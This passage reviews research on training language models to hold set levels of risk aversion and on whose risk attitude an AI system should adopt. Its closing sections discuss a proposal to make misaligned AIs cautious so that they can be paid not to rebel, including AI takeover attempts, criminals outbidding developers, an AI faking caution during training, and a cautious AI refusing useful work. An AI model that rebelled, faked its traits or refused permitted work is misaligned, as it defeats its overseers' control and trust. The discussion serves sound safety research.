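These results are strong evidence that good conduct can spread from one field to another. They are weaker evidence about caution in particular, because the team trained all 15 traits together. The marking criteria also favoured more of each trait rather than a specific amount. That works for honesty, where more is nearly always better, but an engineer who wants a model to match a moderately cautious medic can end up making it too cautious.

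### Training a set level of caution

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried to give models precise levels of risk aversion. They chose a utility curve, used it to pick between lotteries in many random pairs, and trained six small models to make the same choices. Training worked, but showing a model up to 40 sample choices in its prompt did not. In a typical case, a Qwen model trained to follow a moderately cautious curve matched the target choice in 89 percent of new pairs. A perfect copy of the curve would have matched 94 percent, because the target choices included some randomness. With four lotteries to choose from, the model matched 78 percent, compared with 86 percent for a perfect copy.

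The researchers then gave trained models the DOSPERT questionnaire. Models trained to seek risk in lotteries scored higher on willingness to take financial risks, but their scores for health, recreational, ethical and social risks changed much less. The trait therefore carried over from lotteries to a questionnaire, though mostly for questions about money. In people, lottery choices and questionnaire answers are only weakly related.

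The model trained to seek the most risk also rated risky activities as less dangerous. The lotteries used in training stated the odds, so they could not have taught it this. Weber and colleagues distinguished a person's attitude to risk from their perception of it, and the training seems to have changed both. A triage system with this side effect might take a risk because it underestimates the danger, when the engineer only wanted it to accept more risk while still judging danger correctly. But the ratings were self-reports, so they may not show what the model would do.

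In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to be cautious in gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on stakes far larger than the world economy. The untrained model chose the safer option in about 2 percent of these cases. Training on worked examples raised the figure to about 70 percent, compared with 52 percent for training on pairs of better and worse answers and 39 percent for steering the model's activations.

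The target in this study was the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is the change in the agent's wealth in dollars. For a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, the average utility is −0.684, and the certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. The curve soon becomes almost flat, so larger prizes add very little. A coin toss for $10,000 is worth only $69 to this agent, and so is a coin toss for $1 million. No medic or investor is likely to be this cautious about large gains.

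Very large stakes are therefore a poor test of whether a model has learned the exact curve. In one question, the first option has a 14 percent chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise pays $28,000, for an average payoff of about $14,000. The second has a 22 percent chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise pays $890,000, for an average of about $679,000. The target agent takes the first option because, with this curve, the possible loss outweighs everything else. A model that picked the option with the smaller chance of a big loss would also get the question right, without knowing the curve.

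### Caution as part of a character

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) put the same curve into a constitution describing an agent that is careful with its own money and computing resources but still accepts clearly good bets. The student model wrote its own answers to 960 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for a 20 percent raise. A copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, then calculated how likely it would have been to write each word. Training moved the student toward the words that this copy was more likely to write. None of the dilemmas looked like the test, which offered menus of gambles with stated odds.

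The table shows how often two Gemma models chose the option that the target curve favours, with whichever of 12 constitutions worked best for each model. The last column is for a model trained on 1,000 worked examples of small gambles, 300 of which had options exactly tied for best.

| What is at stake | Gemma 12B, untrained | Gemma 12B, character | Gemma 31B, untrained | Gemma 31B, character | Gemma 31B, examples |
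|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own money, larger sums | 10% | 86% | 14% | 91% | 89% |
| Hours of computing time | 19% | 75% | 23% | 81% | 54% |
| Lives saved | 16% | 32% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| A user's money | 23% | 57% | 21% | 26% | 81% |

Caution about money carried over well to computing time but poorly to lives, and in the larger model it did not carry over to lives at all. This may be partly because the constitution instructed the model to be cautious only with its own resources and to follow a user's wishes with the user's money. The last column supports this explanation, since the model that learned from examples had no such instruction and was cautious with a user's money 81 percent of the time. Character training therefore seems able to limit a trait as well as spread it, though the limit held less well in the smaller model.

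Constitutions written as statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better in all four models than those written as rules beginning with "whenever". In the simplest version, the larger Gemma model made the target choice about its own money 83 percent of the time with statements and 56 percent with rules. This fits the earlier distinction between a surgeon's caution and a hospital rule. Adding worked examples of gambles to the constitution usually made the results worse.

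Training was much less effective on the menus in two Qwen models, whose best results were 54 and 39 percent, up from 44 and 19. Dhoot and colleagues also tested the models without menus. They hid the decision inside a longer piece of work, had the model act through a software tool, replaced the odds with words such as "likely", or asked it to divide a budget. On these tests the same Qwen models made the target choice 90 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on worked examples. As with people, how cautious a model appears depends largely on how caution is measured.

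High scores on those four tests don't prove that a model learned the right degree of caution, because a model that avoided every gamble would also do well. A further test used gambles that the target agent should accept but an agent ten times as cautious should refuse. The larger Gemma model refused every one without doing the calculation. On a separate set of favourable bets, its share of correct choices fell from 82 percent before training to 62 percent after. Training had made the model more cautious than the constitution specified.

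The training had side effects too. All four models became more likely to prefer an immediate reward to a larger, later one, which would be a serious fault in a system that manages a pension or a blood supply. Even training on a constitution with nothing about risk, which described the friendly keeper of a small-town mineral collection, raised the smaller Gemma model's share of cautious choices about money from 10 to 22 percent.

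A developer might get closer to the right level of a trait by making the level adjustable. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that takes the desired level of risk as an input and can interpolate to levels it wasn't trained on. But risk in that paper means the chance of a rare but harmful output, and a model that can vary how strictly it avoids toxic text may not be able to match a medic's choices between treatments.

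### Does trained caution carry over better than a person's?

Trained caution carries over between similar decisions better than human caution does, but it doesn't carry over reliably between different ones. In the smaller Gemma model, training raised the share of cautious choices by 76 percentage points for money and 57 for computing time, so about three-quarters of the effect carried over. The proportion was the same in the larger model. About a fifth of the effect carried over to choices about lives in the smaller model, and none did in the larger.

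For comparison, Alcoa employees' caution about health insurance correlated only 0.29 with their caution about short-term disability insurance and 0.06 with their caution about pension investments. The model results are shares of choices, not correlations, so only the broad patterns can be compared. The constitution also told the models to be careful only with their own resources, while the employees had no comparable instruction.

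Research on people mostly compares how they rank against each other in different situations, while training studies test whether an intervention changes a model's behaviour in each situation. An intervention can change scores on every test even if models' scores on one test barely predict their scores on another. In OpenAI's results, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.11 across its models from o3 to GPT-5.5, yet training on beneficial traits improved scores on more than four-fifths of the tests.

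With a correlation that low, a good result on one test is a poor predictor of the result on the next. A developer who wants a model to show a medic's caution in triage therefore can't rely on a test about money, or on a high average over many subjects, which is also unreliable for people. The safest course is to train and test the model on decisions about patients, including some in which the medic would take the risk.

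## Whose attitude to risk should an AI system have?

A pension adviser's attitude to risk might be the wrong one to build into an AI system, even if it could be measured perfectly, because the saver, not the adviser, will live on the pension. A developer could instead use the saver's own attitude, a professional or legal standard, complete indifference to risk, or a level of caution chosen for safety.

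These candidates can lead to different decisions even when everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose a saver with $100,000 will retire in a year. A deposit would turn the money into $103,000 for certain. Three funds each have two equally likely results: $94,000 or $118,000 for a cautious fund, $78,000 or $144,000 for a balanced one, and $50,000 or $180,000 for a share fund. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, the sure amount that would be worth as much as each option. Under the utility function used earlier, that amount is (average of x^(1−r))^(1/(1−r)), where x is the final amount of money.

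| Attitude used | Deposit | Cautious fund | Balanced fund | Share fund | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (r = 0) | 103 | 106 | 111 | 115 | Share fund |
| Adviser's (r = 0.5) | 103 | 105.7 | 108.5 | 104.9 | Balanced fund |
| Saver's (r = 2) | 103 | 104.6 | 101.2 | 78.3 | Cautious fund |
| Developer's safe default (r = 5) | 103 | 102.7 | 90.9 | 59.4 | Deposit |

A legal standard might instead only rule out some options. For example, a 10 percent cap on possible losses in the last year before retirement would exclude the balanced and share funds but leave open the choice between the other two options.

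### Matching the user

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two kinds of AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user and should take the risks the user would. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the level of risk, though users may be able to choose from a menu, as American employees do with ready-made pension portfolios.

Whether a tool or a proxy is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose an adviser secretly makes a wild bet with a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client's caution was only a strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing, which favors a tool. If she also cares about not being exposed to such bets, the adviser has harmed her even though she is richer, which favors a proxy.

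A proxy has to learn its user's attitude to risk. It could imitate recorded behaviour, such as trades in an investment app, follow the user's own description, or fit a model to the user's choices between gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on gambles. They point to the disagreement between methods and to a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which people were more cautious with real payoffs than with hypothetical ones. Higher stakes made people more cautious only when the money was real. An assistant that quizzes a new user would presumably use hypothetical gambles.

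They suggest sorting users into five classes by their answers, from 0 to 10, to the German survey's general question. In their example, an agent would send someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, someone in the middle class three hours before, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The agent would then adjust to the user's behaviour in a given area of life, without applying what it learned there to other areas. The classes are coarse because a precise model of noisy answers would mostly fit the noise.

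This advice fits the evidence that self-ratings are more reliable than lottery tasks, but even coarse classes will often be wrong. About two in five of the people a typical self-rating places in the boldest third would fall outside it if they answered again. The airport times are only illustrations. Dohmen and colleagues found that questions about a specific context best predicted behaviour in that context, so a travel assistant would probably do better to ask about travel.

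### Limits on matching

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers share responsibility for what their agents do, and so owe users a duty of care. A driver is reckless if she knows her brakes are bad and drives anyway, and negligent if she never has them checked. To avoid negligence, developers should test how agents with different attitudes to risk perform and publish the results, such as how often users of each travel assistant missed a flight. To avoid recklessness, they may have to refuse some users' wishes. An investment agent that put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets would be hard to defend, even if the client had asked for it. The researchers give no general threshold for recklessness, because it depends on the stakes and the setting.

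Matching an AI system to its user's attitude to risk can also endanger other people. A self-driving car matched to someone who is extremely cautious about being late might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, putting pedestrians at risk.

Delegation can change which attitude to risk makes sense for the user. Many people would refuse a coin toss that pays $1,000 for heads and costs $750 for tails, but would accept 100 such tosses. Together, the 100 tosses gain $12,500 on average and have about a 7 percent chance of losing money. An assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions and copies its user's caution about each one could give up gains that the user would want.

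For these reasons, and because individual attitudes are so hard to measure, Clatterbuck and colleagues lean toward off-the-shelf tools.

### Taking risks for someone else

Philosophers have asked the same question about human decision-makers. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Johanna Thoma distinguishes three possible answers. When we choose for others, we may be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, required to use one particular attitude, or required to defer to the people affected.

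Only the first answer clearly leaves room for an expert's own attitude to risk. If a medic must defer to her patient, her caution is irrelevant once she knows what the patient wants. If there is one required attitude, hers matters only if it matches. A developer who copies her caution therefore has to assume either that she is free to use it or that it reflects a standard of good practice, and the second assumption is hard to maintain when experts disagree. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer some support for giving professionals this freedom, noting that doctors don't have to order every possible test for an anxious patient or perform a dangerous operation because a bold patient wants it.

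Often nobody knows the patient's attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that we should then choose as if the person had the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a driver discovers that the back seatbelts in a carpool are broken. She would need everyone's permission to drive anyway, but she could fix the seatbelts and arrive late without asking, even if everyone turned out to prefer the ride without seatbelts.

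Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them gains. Treating losses as worse already assumes a strong aversion to risk. The pension example partly supports both sides. Giving a risk-neutral saver the deposit costs her the equivalent of $12,000, because she values the share fund at $115,000. Giving the share fund to a saver with an r of 5 costs the equivalent of $43,600. With these payoffs, too much caution is harmful, but less so than too little.

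Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, goes further and argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for someone else even when its expected utility is lower. This seems easiest to justify when all the options are bad, as they often are in triage.

Choosing for several people at once is even harder. *What we together risk* (2021) describes two climbers roped together in mist. The one in front must decide for both whether to go on, but the other is more cautious. A medic with six wounded soldiers is in a similar position, and some of the soldiers may be unable to speak. Under Buchak's principle, the medic would follow the most cautious reasonable attitude among them, which gives one patient a great deal of influence over how the others are treated. In a later talk, Buchak (2026) argues that taking risks for another person is closely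 connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people. If so, a system needs more than a caution score to choose between patients.

### Caution by design

A developer can also choose an attitude to risk that is neither the user's nor an expert's. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be cautious about their own resources, such as money and computing power. Such a system would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. They aim to limit the harm from a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If the AI is cautious enough, people can pay it not to rebel.

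Their running example is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. It leads to the same choices as the curve that Zhang and colleagues used in training. Utility never exceeds 1, however much the AI gains. Suppose that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning control of everything and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. Its expected utility is then at most 0.5. Suppose also that the AI sees only a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. It will cooperate if

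0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This is true when x is more than 100 × ln(51), or about $393. Spread over time, that comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year. If the AI thought payment was 90 percent likely, $82 would be enough. A risk-neutral AI would require more than half the universe's resources, even if it were certain that people would pay.

Designing a trait this way requires much less precision than copying one. If the number in the exponent were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment would rise to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be worthwhile for a very capable system. But if the number were ten times larger, the AI would be so cautious that it would prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of earning $394.

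The curve is unsuitable for the user's money. An AI that applied it to the pension would value the balanced fund at about $78,069, barely more than the fund's worst result. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest paying the AI so that it is rewarded for risk-neutral decisions about the user's wealth, much as hedge funds design bonuses for traders who are cautious with their own money. It is unclear whether training can keep the AI's attitude to its own money separate from its attitude to the user's, because Dhoot and colleagues only partly managed this in their smaller Gemma model.

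### Objections and replies

The argument fails for an AI that is almost certain its rebellion would succeed, because no promise of payment can seem more reliable to it. Thornley and MacAskill accept this but expect less powerful systems to come first. People could pay those systems to reveal their real goals and to help with safety research.

In an online forum comment on the proposal, Michael Dickens doubted that developers could instill the trait in a superintelligent AI. If they knew how to make such an AI cautious about pursuing a bad goal, they would presumably also know how to give it a good one. Thornley replied that he is unsure whether the training would work, but thinks it is likely enough to be worth trying. Caution is easier to reward correctly than obedience, because a formula gives the right answer to every gamble, whereas it is hard to check whether millions of lines of code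 follow an instruction. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, caution carried over, though imperfectly, from small to enormous hypothetical stakes. But no safe experiment can offer an AI a real chance to take over, and an AI that already had hidden goals might fake caution during training.

Another commenter argued that bold AIs might be safer, because they would attempt takeovers early, fail and alert everyone to the danger. Thornley answered that an AI would probably attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 1 percent, which is a considerable risk to accept. People might also dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction.

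Outsiders could try to bribe a cautious AI. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would care more about whether an offer is credible than about its size, and would have more reason to trust its developers than outsiders. But giving credibility this much weight would also help any outsider the AI trusted more than its developers. If the AI saw a 60 percent chance that a criminal would pay and a 51 percent chance that its developers would, the criminal could outbid the developers with about $190, however much the developers offered.

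A cautious AI might also refuse useful work. If it cared only about human welfare and applied a similar curve to that welfare, it might reject a plan that would almost certainly help many people but slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill advise against giving an AI both their curve and this goal, and prefer one that follows instructions within limits. Payment would still persuade the welfare-minded AI to accept moderate increases in risk, but they concede that payment might fail if an instruction made a very small risk 1,000 times larger.

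### A constant trait, a variable one or a rule?

A specification that calls for a constant trait has to define what stays constant. To a system with an r of 2, an even chance of $50 or $150 is worth $75, and an even chance of $50,000 or $150,000 is worth $75,000, each a quarter less than the average payoff. To a system with Thornley and MacAskill's curve, the small gamble is worth $88 and the large one only $50,069. A developer who tested both systems with small sums would conclude that the second was less cautious, although it is far more cautious with large sums.

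Thornley and MacAskill want this kind of constancy because it means the AI's choices do not depend on how much it already owns. The AI does not become bolder as it gets richer, and trainers can judge its answers without knowing its wealth. If it refuses one coin toss, it also refuses 100 independent tosses of the same kind, so considering them together does not make it bolder. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that people are not like this, and for the user with 100 small decisions, such consistency would be a fault.

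An attitude that varies with the situation is better for acting on people's behalf, because people are more cautious in some areas of life than in others. It can also vary with who bears the risk, and some models already choose more cautiously for a human than for themselves. One of Clatterbuck and colleagues' options is an agent that is more careful with large investments than with restaurant bookings. But someone has to set the level of caution for each situation, and the system has to recognise which situation it is in. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* offers an alternative that lets users select the level themselves without retraining the model, though a developer would still have to decide how far users could lower it.

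A rule such as the 10 percent cap on losses is easier to check and doesn't require measuring anyone's attitude to risk. But it can be too loose or too strict. If prices rose by 15 percent in a year, the deposit would lose about a tenth of its buying power but still count as perfectly safe under a cap stated in dollars. The same cap would be too strict for a 30-year-old, who has decades to recover from a bad year.

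A specification can combine these approaches. For the saver who is about to retire, the cap would exclude the balanced and share funds, and the system would choose the cautious fund based on her own attitude to risk. If nobody knew her attitude, the system would choose the deposit as the safe default. In either case, it would ignore the adviser's attitude but would still need the adviser's estimates of how the funds might perform.
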